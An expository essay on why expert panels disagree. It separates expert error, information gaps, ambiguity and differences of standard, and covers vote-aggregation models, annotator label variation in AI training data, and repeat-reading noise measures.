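# Telling Ambiguous Questions from Expert Error When a Panel Disagrees

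## What a divided panel can mean

When a hospital, a court or a company that builds AI models needs a dependable answer to a hard question, it often asks a panel of several experts, who judge independently, at least at first. Each question or case, together with the material for answering it, is called an item. The experts often disagree about an item, and any such disagreement is called a split. Sometimes a split means that some of the experts are wrong, but it can also mean that the question has no single correct answer, in which case none of them need be wrong.

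Two example items each divide five experts three to two. In the X-ray item, five radiologists look at the same chest X-ray of a man with a fever and a cough, and three say it shows pneumonia while two say it doesn't. The man either has pneumonia or doesn't, and a CT scan, a laboratory culture or the course of his illness over the next week can usually settle which.

In the urgency item, five emergency physicians read a short description of a woman who had chest pain yesterday and whose heart tracing and blood tests were normal. They advise whether she should go to an emergency department today or see her own doctor within the week. Three say today, and two say she can wait. Following her for a month would show whether she had a heart attack, but not who gave the better advice. Advice to wait can be sound even if she then has a heart attack, because part of the question is how much risk is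 acceptable.

Splits like these are common. In *Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, a study of 169 X-rays of children with suspected pneumonia in northern England, the first radiology report and a specialist's second reading differed in 22% of cases. Experts can disagree even more about urgency. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, raters used the same scoring tool to sort thirty written cases into four levels of urgency. Nine cases received all four levels, and only three received the same level from everyone. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice*, six emergency physicians judged 26 cases on which earlier judges had differed, and all six agreed on nine. Because the researchers chose contested cases, this result overstates how often physicians disagree in general.

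### Four causes of a split

Expert error is a wrong answer to an item whose one correct answer can be worked out from the material given. For example, three radiologists might spot a patch of infected lung partly hidden behind the heart on the X-ray, while two miss it. The majority can also be wrong, for instance if the three mistook a harmless shadow for infection.

An information gap exists when the item has one correct answer but the material given does not settle it. Suppose the man came to hospital a few hours after his first symptoms, before an infection would be visible on an X-ray. No radiologist could tell from this image whether he has pneumonia, and one who answers correctly is lucky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two siblings who remember the family piano standing in different rooms. There is a correct answer about where it stood, but their conflicting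 memories may be the only evidence left.

An item is ambiguous when it has several defensible readings or fits several categories, so that more than one answer is valid. "Does this film show pneumonia?" can mean "does it have the appearance that radiologists classify as pneumonia?" or "does this patient have an infection?", and the answers can differ for the same film. The boundaries of the categories can also be unclear. In the study of children's X-rays, patchy changes and changes near the root of the lung produced the most disagreement, and the researchers concluded that experts should review the radiological definition of pneumonia in children. When a question has two readings, the person who asked it can say which one they meant, but further facts about the patient can't settle that.

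A difference of standard arises when experts see the same facts but apply different values, risk tolerances or cut-off points. There are data on such differences for the urgency item. In *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022) asked 126 people at an emergency medicine conference what risk they would accept when sending home a patient with symptoms of a heart problem. The risk was of death, a heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart within about a month. Half would accept 0.01% to 0.1%. Another 31% would accept 1% to 2%, the range the American College of Emergency Physicians had recommended in 2018.

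Suppose the woman's risk is 0.5%, about what the studies cited by Samuels and colleagues found for patients with low scores on the usual checklists. A physician who tolerates a risk of 0.1% would send her to the emergency department, while one who tolerates 1% would let her wait, even though they agree on every fact about her. The survey's percentages are rough because the sample was small, respondents volunteered from among more than 2,000 online attendees, and the word "missed" may have made some of them more cautious. But an identical survey from before the 2018 guideline gave nearly the same result, so publishing an official standard apparently did not bring physicians into agreement.

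| Cause | Does one correct answer exist? | Can an expert reach it from the material given? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert error | Yes | Yes |
| Information gap | Yes | No |
| Ambiguity | No, several answers are valid | Any valid answer is within reach, but nothing in the material singles one out |
| Difference of standard | Only after someone fixes the standard | Yes, once the standard is fixed |

### Earlier ways of sorting disagreement

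An older view treated agreement as a mark of expertise, so a split was a sign of incompetence, bias or private interest. *Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) traces this view to work from the 1970s. It lists ten causes of disagreement, drawn from the literature and from interviews with experts, in three groups: those related to the expert, to the information, and to the uncertainty inherent in science. Financial interest is on that list but not among the four causes above, which assume that each expert reports an honest judgment.

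Jeryl Mumpower and Thomas Stewart broke with the older view in their 1996 paper *Expert Judgment and Expert Disagreement*. They argued that competent, honest and disinterested experts go on disagreeing because of the way human judgment works. Their starting point was Social Judgment Theory, which describes an expert's judgment as a weighted sum of cues:

J = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For the urgency item, the cues x might be the woman's age, her type of pain and her test results, and the weights w are how much each cue counts for a given physician. A researcher estimates the weights from many judgments by each physician and compares them to see where two physicians differ. The method works only if the experts define the problem in the same way, have the same information and organise it by the same principles. In a 1996 newsletter of the Brunswik Society, an association of judgment researchers,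 Mumpower wrote that the field still lacked good tools for diagnosing or treating several other sources of disagreement.

Two of Mumpower and Stewart's conditions correspond roughly to causes in the table. When experts define the problem differently, the question is ambiguous. When they have different information, the cause resembles an information gap, except that in an information gap the whole panel lacks what it needs, whereas here each expert may hold a piece. Differences in how experts weight the evidence are harder to classify. We can't tell from the weights alone whether a physician who gives little weight to the type of pain is mistaken about how well it predicts heart attacks, which is expert error, or worries less about missing one, which is a difference of standard.

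Xu and Jurgens (2026) propose a different scheme for language data in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works on disagreement among annotators, the people who label examples for training AI models. They sort the sources of disagreement into data factors such as ambiguous or poor-quality text, task factors such as unclear instructions or the choice of rating scale, and annotator factors such as background, preferences and mistakes. These factors interact: unclear instructions, for instance, can make an annotator inconsistent. The scheme helps find where a split enters the process. It also shows more clearly than the four causes that the people who design the task can create splits themselves, for example by asking for a fine-grained rating where a yes or no would do.

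Sorting the causes of disagreement into annotator factors and data factors is less useful for deciding whether anyone is wrong. Annotator factors include both mistakes and preferences, and data factors include both missing context and inherently ambiguous language. Someone who knows only that a split comes from the annotators still does not know whether the item has a correct answer.

The usual term for valid differences is human label variation. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) defines it as plausible variation in annotation, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty had already argued against the assumption that every item has one true label in their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*. According to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician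 Disagreement in HealthBench*, they traced disagreement to ambiguous content, underspecified guidelines and differences among annotators. The amount of valid variation depends on the task. Plank cites one study of human judgments about language that found plausible variation in at least a fifth of its data.

Plank's definition of human label variation includes ambiguity, differences of standard, and variation that comes from an annotator's uncertainty. Two radiologists may do their best with an unreadable film and guess differently, but one of them is still wrong about the patient's lungs. Human label variation therefore includes some disagreements that come from the information gap, and a trainer who preserves all of it will preserve some wrong answers.

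*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) proposes using the type of task to decide whether disagreement is noise or information. Its scale, taken from earlier work on content analysis, runs from surface facts such as word counts, through patterns that guidelines can define but on which reasonable people still differ, to judgments such as whether a text is sexist. The paper treats disagreement about surface facts as noise to remove, and more of it as information to keep further along the scale. The weakness of sorting by task is that one task can produce both kinds of disagreement. Radiologists reading films on the same morning may disagree about one film because someone overlooked a patch, and about the next because nobody could read it.

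Strict definitions can make a panel agree without making its answers right. Kraus and Kroll recount an example from television research. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles defined violence strictly enough to get high agreement among its coders, but the definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Why the cause matters when a model learns from experts

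A company that trains a model on expert answers usually wants one reference answer per item for scoring both experts and models, and it often uses the majority's answer. This does little harm while the model is much weaker than the experts, because any of them would agree that most of its mistakes are wrong, but it becomes a problem when the model is about as good as the panel.

Suppose the model sides with the two radiologists who saw no pneumonia. If the three in the majority made an error, the model is right but is scored as wrong, and further training pushes it towards the error. If the film does not settle the matter, more skill at reading films will not help, and the useful output is a probability or a request for another test. If the model instead sides with the two physicians who would let the woman wait, that may only mean that its cut-off differs from the one most of the panel used.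 More training on majority answers would then teach the model the majority's tolerance for risk, which is not the same as accuracy.

A model surpasses the panel if it is right more often on items that have one correct answer. Given the same material as the experts, it can do this reliably only where they have made errors. The urgency item contains a partial exception, because the woman's risk is a factual quantity. A model might estimate that risk better than all five physicians, but someone would still have to tell it how much risk is too much.

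Even when a question has a factual answer, a claim to have outperformed experts depends on where the reference answers came from. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The reference answers were radiologists' own readings of the same X-rays, so CheXNet's advantage was closer agreement with other radiologists. It might have ranked differently if it had been judged against tests on the patients themselves.

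### What "no single correct answer" can mean

Some disputes raise no philosophical difficulty. In *Persistent disagreement*, Elgin describes a flute that Dan believes is in tune and Dora, who has perfect pitch, believes is not. One of them is wrong, and it is easy to find out which. Panels often face disputes that are harder to settle, but that difficulty does not show that they have no correct answer.

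Whether people can resolve a dispute depends on the methods they share, which is a separate matter from whether the question has an answer. Melchior (2023), in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, discusses a creationist who holds on biblical grounds that the Earth is 6,000 years old and a scientist who holds on geological grounds that it is billions of years old. Argument will not bring them together if neither accepts a source that the other trusts, but it can if the creationist accepts even one geological method that can override scripture. The Earth's age is the same in both cases.

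Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, held that there is a right answer even in hard cases, where statutes and precedents seem to run out and good lawyers disagree, though many lawyers had given up on that idea. He argued that law consists of principles as well as rules, and that the right decision follows from the principles that best fit and justify the legal record. In his view, an ideal judge with unlimited time and skill, whom he named Hercules, would find that decision. H. L. A. Hart, his main opponent, held that rules have an uncertain fringe where judges have to choose.

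On Dworkin's view, when a court splits three to two, one side has made an error. Someone could reason better than the court, but no later event would confirm it, and the only check would be more legal argument. One could extend this view to the urgency item by saying that the purposes of emergency medicine best justify one cut-off, and that physicians who use another are mistaken about values. I think the extension is weaker than the original, because a court has to give one ruling for a legal system that aims to be coherent, whereas nothing obliges five physicians, or their patients, to share a single tolerance for risk.

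Epistemicists about vagueness, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that borderline cases have sharp answers that nobody can know. Suppose a thousand chest films are arranged in a row, each very slightly cloudier than the one before, from plainly clear to plainly infected. If no single step changed the answer to "Is this film infected?" from no to yes, the last film would be clear too. Epistemicists therefore accept that one step does change the answer, and they explain why we cannot find it. A radiologist who correctly says yes to the first infected film could not have told it from the film just before, and would have wrongly said yes to that one too. Her correct belief came too close to being false to count as knowledge.

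On this view, when a panel splits over a borderline film, one side is right, but no expert or model could know which, however capable or well informed. The usual objection is that radiologists seem to use words like "patchy" far too loosely to give them exact boundaries.

Defenders of faultless disagreement go further and deny that anyone has to be wrong. Max Kölbel's "Faultless Disagreement" (2004) defines it as a case in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Matters of taste are the standard examples. One objection is that either the claim or its negation is true, so one of the two people believes something false, which is a mistake. Kölbel replies by making truth relative to a perspective, so that each person's belief can be true relative to their own.

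On this view, "she can wait" in the urgency item would be true relative to a tolerance of 1% and false relative to one of 0.1%. A model could not surpass the panel on that question, though it could give the right answer for each tolerance. Critics reply that if each physician is right by a private standard, the two have answered different questions and don't contradict each other, which would make the difference in standards an ambiguity. Both accounts require somebody to name the standard before an answer counts as correct, so in practice the split is handled in much the same way.

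### Several causes in one panel

A yes-or-no answer to the X-ray item depends on a cut-off as well as on the facts. *The role of diagnostic skill*, published by Microeconomic Insights, summarises research by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu on 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. In their model, a radiologist first judges how likely pneumonia is, and the accuracy of that judgement is the radiologist's skill. The radiologist then decides how high the likelihood must be to diagnose pneumonia, which depends on how much worse it seems to miss a case than to treat a healthy patient.

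Suppose a radiologist treats a missed case of pneumonia as k times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of pneumonia is p, the expected loss is kp from saying no and 1 − p from saying yes, so yes is the better answer when p is above 1/(1 + k). Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated k at 5.60 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile and 7.91 for one at the 90th, which puts their cut-offs at about 15% and 11%. If these two radiologists are equally skilled and both think a film has a 13% chance of showing pneumonia, the first will say no and the second will say yes.

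Skill also mattered, somewhat more than preference. Removing the differences in skill would have cut the variation in diagnosis rates by 39%, compared with 29% for preference. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, which makes sense if less skilled readers know that a miss is serious and say yes more often to protect themselves. The estimates depend on the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists and on assumptions about how skill and preference are distributed, but the pattern is hard to explain by preferences alone. So in the X-ray item, one of the two "no" votes could come from a radiologist who overlooked the patch and the other from one who saw it and judged it too faint to count.

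Borgohain and Mariathas looked for causes of disagreement in HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which physicians judged whether a model's reply met a given criterion. Physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. A separate group process had already tagged the kind of uncertainty in the conversation for 8,526 of these cases. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the phrasing was unclear. They split on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

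The result favours information gaps as a cause, with two reservations. The tag for missing context also covered ambiguous phrasing, so it mixes two of the four causes. The physicians were also grading replies, not answering the medical questions. On an unsettled question, they may well agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty, which would keep the split rate low even though the question has no agreed answer.

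The tags also explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split, and the medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the identity of the physician explained little more. Most of the variation was specific to particular combinations of reply, criterion and grader. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians had graded, so most splits were one vote against one, which any cause in the table could produce.

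## What the votes alone can and cannot show

For a single item, the vote distribution (the share of the panel that gives each answer) cannot show why the experts disagree. For example, one question might have a single correct answer that each expert has a 60% chance of finding, while another has two valid answers and each expert has a 60% chance of choosing the more popular one. With five experts, the chance of three votes for the likelier answer and two for the other is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 35%, in both cases. Even with a thousand experts, both questions will get about 600 votes to 400, give or take 15 or so. Every possible count is equally probable under both explanations, because its probability depends on the 60% figure and not on the reason for it.

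If 600 of 1,000 experts choose the same answer, a larger panel would give a more precise estimate of that 60% but no more information about why the experts disagree. The count is also consistent with each expert having only a 40% chance of finding the correct answer, in which case the 600 are wrong.

Even if experts also report how sure they are, their responses may not show which answer is right. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proved this with two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most people say yes to both, but only the second is true. The proof assumes that respondents reason perfectly from what they know. On both questions, two thirds of them vote yes with a confidence of 2/3, and one third vote no with a confidence of 5/6. The votes and confidence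 ratings are therefore the same for both questions, although the correct answers differ.

The difference is in what the respondents expected. In the example, 20 out of 21 people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two thirds would if it were not. For Columbia, two thirds would vote yes if it were the capital, and only one sixth if it were not. A yes vote of two thirds is therefore low for Philadelphia and high for Columbia. Prelec and colleagues use this by asking people to predict how others will vote, then choosing the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Across 490 items, including skin lesions judged by dermatologists, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. But it needs predictions as well as votes, and because it picks one answer for every question, it cannot flag a question that has two.

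Without such extra evidence, people tend to interpret a split by habit. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* that most projects that collect labels from crowds assume each question has one right answer and treat disagreement as a sign of poor work. Others treat it as a sign of ambiguity. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, argue that if annotators split 6–4 on whether a comment is toxic, "either classification is defensible". Their scoring rule penalizes a model about seven times as much for an error on a 10–0 item as for one on a 6–4 item. That is reasonable for toxicity, which has no sharp boundary. But if ten radiologists split 6–4 because four missed a patch of infection, the rule would give only a small penalty to a model that missed it too.

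### The odds that the majority is right

Votes are more informative if we can assume that the item has one correct answer and that the experts err independently. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely the majority is to be right under these assumptions. List's *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (2004) gives a more general version of his result.

Suppose each expert is right with probability p, and that h experts vote for one answer and k for the other. If the answer with h votes is correct, the probability of this result is proportional to pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ. If the other answer is correct, it is proportional to (1 − p)ʰpᵏ. When both answers were equally likely beforehand, dividing the one by the other gives the odds that the majority is right:

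odds = (p / (1 − p))ʰ⁻ᵏ

Each vote for one answer cancels a vote for the other, so only the majority's lead matters. A 3–2 split has a lead of one, so the majority is as likely to be right as a single expert asked alone. If each expert is right 80% of the time, for example, a 3–2 majority is also right 80% of the time.

| Vote | Each expert right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
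| 4–1 | 77% | 93% | 98% |
| 5–0 | 88% | 99% | 99.9% |

List draws the surprising conclusion from the formula that a 507–493 vote is stronger evidence than a 12–0 vote, because a lead of 14 is larger than a lead of 12. If each expert is right 60% of the time, the majority is right with a probability of 99.7% in the larger panel and 99.2% in the smaller one. But a thousand independent experts who are each right 60% of the time should cast about 600 votes for the correct answer, and 507 is six standard deviations below that. The 507–493 vote is therefore good evidence that the formula's assumptions are false. The item may be harder than the others, the experts may share a mistake, or the question may have two valid answers. Five votes are usually too few to reveal such a problem.

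The result of the formula also depends on how likely each answer was before the vote. If only one in ten patients with these symptoms has pneumonia, and radiologists who are right 80% of the time vote 3–2 for pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia is 31%, provided the radiologists haven't already allowed for how rare it is.

A further assumption is that experts are equally accurate whichever answer is correct. Radiologists who fear missing a case of pneumonia may vote yes on 90% of films from patients who have it, but no on only 60% of films from patients who don't. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each no vote divides them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Three yes votes and two no votes would therefore lower the probability of pneumonia from 50% to 24%, even though most of the panel voted yes.

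The formula does not check whether a correct answer exists. For the urgency item, it would give a probability of 60% or 80% that the woman should go to the emergency department today, even though nobody had specified how much risk was acceptable.

### What votes across many items add

If every item has one correct answer and experts make errors independently, we can estimate how often each expert is right from their votes on many items, though not from a single vote. Suppose three experts answer a long series of yes-or-no questions. Anna is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carla 60%. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so Anna and Ben agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of the questions. Anna and Carla agree on 58%, and Ben and Carla on 56%.

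These three agreement rates are enough to work out how often each expert is right. Doubling each rate and subtracting one removes the agreement that guessing would produce, and leaves 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Each is the product of two experts' scores, where an expert who is right with probability p has a score of 2p − 1. Multiplying the two numbers that involve Anna and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of her score. Her score is 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time.

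Four experts are also enough to test the assumptions. The adjusted agreement rate for experts 1 and 2 times the rate for experts 3 and 4 should equal the rate for 1 and 3 times the rate for 2 and 4, because both products contain all four experts' scores. The products will differ if experts 1 and 2 read the questions one way, experts 3 and 4 read them another way, and answers under the two readings match only as often as expected by chance. In that case, agreement within each pair stays high, but adjusted agreement across the pairs falls to zero.

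Dawid and Skene's 1979 model uses such records to estimate the correct answers and the experts' reliability together. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and scores each expert against them. It then gives more weight to the better experts, revises the answers, and repeats until the results settle. This can overturn a majority. In the X-ray item, if the three radiologists who said yes are each right 60% of the time and the two who said no are each right 90% of the time, the probability that the correct answer is no is 96%.

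The model assumes that every item has a single true answer and, as Kang and Mussmann note, treats disagreement as a nuisance. It therefore estimates one correct answer even for an ambiguous item. An expert who consistently takes a less common but valid reading gets a low reliability score, which reduces the weight of that expert's votes on every other item. Screening out careless workers can also penalize valid but uncommon readings. Dumitrache and colleagues accept that several answers can be valid, but they remove workers who constantly disagree with the rest. From the votes alone, a worker whose reading nobody else shares looks much like one who isn't paying attention.

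Votes across items can also reveal that two experts use different cut-offs. Suppose two physicians disagree on 40 items like the urgency item. If the same physician advised "today" on all 40, she either accepts less risk than the other or consistently estimates it as higher, but the votes don't show whether she is making an error or applying a different standard. If each physician was the more cautious one on about 20, slips or different readings of particular cases are more likely.

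### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists face a version of this problem when they ask members of a community about local plants or illnesses, because they can't look up the answers and don't know in advance who is well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory in *Culture as Consensus* to estimate the answers and each person's knowledge using only the agreement among responses. The theory assumes that the same answers are correct for everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person's level of knowledge is the same for every question.

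For questions with L possible answers, if person i knows the answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses, two people give the same answer with probability

DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

With two possible answers, D is the score in the example of Anna, Ben and Carla. The researchers then put the adjusted agreement rates into a table with one row and one column per person. If the assumptions hold, a single score for each person accounts for the whole table, apart from sampling error. Factor analysis finds the set of scores that fits the table best, then the set that best fits what remains, and so on. Each set's eigenvalue measures how much of the table that set accounts for.

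When the first eigenvalue is much larger than the second and all the scores in the first set are positive, the data fit a single answer key. Romney and colleagues asked that the first set account for several times as much as the second, and a ratio of three to one later became the usual rule of thumb. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, instead proposed judging the fit by how much the theory reduces error in accounting for people's responses.

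To check the method, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a general-knowledge test of 40 true-or-false questions. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five to one. The method's estimates of each student's knowledge, based only on agreement between students, correlated at 0.93 with their actual scores. It found the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. Even with four students, two strong and two weak, it was right on 37, including seven of the ten questions that split them two against two.

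The full group got one question wrong, which asked whether the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most of the students wrongly thought he was, so the method gave the wrong answer too. According to the paper, nobody can guard completely against such errors.

The theory can also show when no shared answer key exists. In an earlier study in Guatemala, about two dozen people sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" remedies. For contagion, the first set of scores accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. For hot and cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and nearly half of the people had negative scores in the first set. The researchers considered whether two groups held different beliefs, but the people with positive scores did not fit a single key either. They concluded that the participants had no coherent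 shared beliefs about which diseases needed hot or cold remedies.

In 2012, Royce Anders and William Batchelder extended cultural consensus theory to allow several answer keys, with each group of people having its own key. This would suit a panel in which some radiologists use "pneumonia" for an appearance on the film and others use it for an infection in the patient. Finding two keys would be good evidence that the panel contains two ways of answering, but one group could share a mistake.

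The three-to-one rule can also overlook a second key. Suppose a panel consists of two equally large and equally skilled groups whose keys give the same answer on a share a of the yes-or-no items. Apart from sampling error, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is then a/(1 − a). If the two meanings of "pneumonia" give the same answer for 80% of films, the ratio is four to one, and the panel appears to have one key. The test misses the other 20%, the films on which the two groups give different answers for valid reasons. Romney and colleagues warned against relying too heavily on the inferred answer to any particular question.

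### Equal skill and shared mistakes

All these methods depend on differences between experts. Suppose five experts are each right 60% of the time, independently, on a long series of questions. Every pair agrees on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the questions. Now suppose every question has two valid answers, and each expert independently chooses the more popular one 60% of the time. Every pair again agrees on 52%. In both cases one score per expert is enough to explain the agreement rates, and cultural consensus theory would infer a single answer key and five poorly informed experts. So when experts are equally competent, adding more items or more experts does not identify the cause of a split.

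If the experts differ in skill, their agreement rates differ too, which counts against the idea that everyone is choosing between valid answers in the same way. But this is limited evidence of a difference in skill, because some experts may regularly prefer the more common reading while others have no preference, and those who prefer it would also agree with the rest of the panel more often. Repeating the questions gives some evidence of another kind. In work that Romney and colleagues cite, people who agreed most with others about the names of manioc plants also agreed most with themselves when asked again.

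Shared mistakes are more dangerous than equal skill because they can make the results look better. Suppose four experts trained together and learned a rule that gives the wrong answer to one question in ten. They answer the rest correctly, so each is right 90% of the time, and they always agree. A fifth expert, who trained elsewhere, is right 95% of the time and makes errors independently of the others. She agrees with each of them on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, of the questions. The theory fits these agreement rates perfectly, but it gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for each of the four and 86% for her. The best expert therefore gets the lowest score, and on the questions where she alone is right, the method gives her answer zero probability.

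Romney and colleagues acknowledge that their method does badly with people who "know" wrong answers. Expert panels are especially prone to this problem because the people who assemble them tend to look for members of similar standing, who often learned from the same teachers and textbooks.

A majority of experts can also be wrong when none of them has learned anything false. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to estimate the price of 90 twentieth-century artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they leaned towards low prices for unfamiliar ones. The vote included this shared knowledge once per person, which made the majority less accurate on expensive works than the average professional.

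### Asking many more people

Researchers in language processing have tried to separate carelessness from real differences by asking far more people than usual about each item. Their main test case is natural language inference, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked 50 people about each of 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets. The raters used a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" to show how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

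They reasoned that if disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the ratings would form a single bell-shaped peak. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings, fitted a one-peak model and a model that allowed several peaks to the rest, and checked which predicted the ten better. A single peak was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a substantial second peak. When the two models differed, the one with several peaks usually predicted the ten ratings better. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

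The disagreement might have been an information gap, caused by context the sentences left out. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wrote new items and showed people two words, two full sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with a paragraph. Fatigue from reading more could explain some of that rise. But the advantage of fitting the ratings with several peaks instead of one also grew between words and sentences, which random inattention would not explain. They suggest that people share default meanings for isolated words, and that extra text gives them more to interpret differently.

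*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. The researchers chose 3,113 of these items because five earlier annotators had split three to two on them. For this part of the dataset, new annotators had to say whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short text. They first had to pass a test of easy items, which about 40% of candidates failed. The researchers also mixed easy items into the work and blocked people who got too many wrong. Those who remained got about 92% of the easy items right.

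The 100 labels show how little we can learn from a 3–2 vote. One text described a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement was that she was listening to music. Three of the five earlier annotators called this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". Another text described a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement was that the person was falling to safety with it. The earlier vote was also 3–2 for "definitely correct", but the new vote was 50–50.

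A 3–2 majority matched the majority answer among 100 people for about 75% of the items that came from image captions and 68% of those from more varied texts. These rates are within the range that Condorcet's formula gives for individuals who are right 60% to 80% of the time, but here the correct answer is only whatever most of the 100 people said.

Carelessness can't explain the 50–50 split. If people slip on about 8% of easy items, slips should produce a minority of about 8%, not 50%, and should not produce a second peak that reappears among new raters. A split that remains as many more people answer must come from something that affects many of them in the same way.

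A shared error fits that description as well as ambiguity does. Nie and colleagues regard low-agreement items as open to different plausible interpretations, and someone could read "falling to safety" in the parachute item as another description of gliding down. But the instructions asked whether the statement was *definitely* correct, and a person gliding at sunrise may be doing it for fun and in no danger. On that reading, the 50 people who chose "definitely correct" made the same mistake as the three who assumed that headphones meant music. Another 10,000 annotators would only make our estimate of how many people make that mistake more precise.

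*SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses ChaosNLI in work on training language models with ambiguous labels, but some of the dataset's labels are probably wrong. In *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 of the items again and later reviewed their own answers. On 37.6% of the items, at least one of the new labels was no longer defended by anyone who had given it.

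## Asking the same expert twice

Asking the same panel twice can distinguish two situations that look identical in a single vote. Suppose a large panel of radiologists splits 60–40 over whether a film shows pneumonia. Every radiologist might be wavering and say yes on 60% of occasions, or 60% of them might say yes every time and 40% no every time. Either way, two radiologists chosen at random agree 52% of the time. But if everyone reads the film again some months later, the wavering radiologists repeat their earlier answers only 52% of the time, while the settled ones always do.

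Researchers give experts a set of items, wait long enough for them to forget their answers, and then give them the same items again without showing them their earlier answers. They compare how often experts contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other. If expert i says yes to an item with probability pᵢ, she contradicts herself with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Two experts from a large panel contradict each other with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the panel's average. The rate between experts exceeds the average rate of self-contradiction by twice the variance of pᵢ, which measures how much the experts' settled tendencies differ. Dividing the average rate of self-contradiction by the rate between experts therefore gives the share of the disagreement that comes from wavering. This share is 100% for the wavering radiologists and zero for the settled ones.

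Asking even five experts twice can provide some evidence about a single item. If each expert picks answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and they first vote 3–2 for A, the chance that all five repeat their answers is 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 3%. If all five do repeat them, and not just from memory, they are probably not guessing.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, 2021) describes unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) explains the book's terms to cancer doctors who outline tumours before radiation treatment. Level noise is a consistent difference between experts, as when one doctor regularly draws larger outlines than another. Pattern noise is variation in how experts respond to particular cases, such as one type of tumour.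 Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing conditions such as fatigue or time pressure. Sibony gave McKinsey Quarterly the example of judges whose sentences vary with outside temperature.

The squares of these quantities add up, with "system noise" as the name for the total:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise² equals stable pattern noise² plus occasion noise². Suppose two radiologists, Dina and Erik, each read two films twice and give the probability of pneumonia as a percentage.

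| | Film 1, first reading | Film 1, second reading | Film 2, first reading | Film 2, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 75 | 55 | 35 | 35 |
| Erik | 25 | 45 | 25 | 25 |

Dina's readings average 50 and Erik's average 30. Each is 10 points from the overall average of 40, so the level variance is 10², or 100. If that were the only difference, Dina would average 20 points above Erik on both films. Instead, she averages 30 points above him on film 1 and 10 points above him on film 2, so each radiologist's average for each film is 5 points from where the level difference alone would put it. The stable pattern variance is therefore 5², or 25. On film 1, each reading is 10 points from that radiologist's average for that film, while on film 2 both radiologists repeat their readings exactly. The occasion variance is therefore 100 for half of the readings and zero for the other half, which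 averages to 50.

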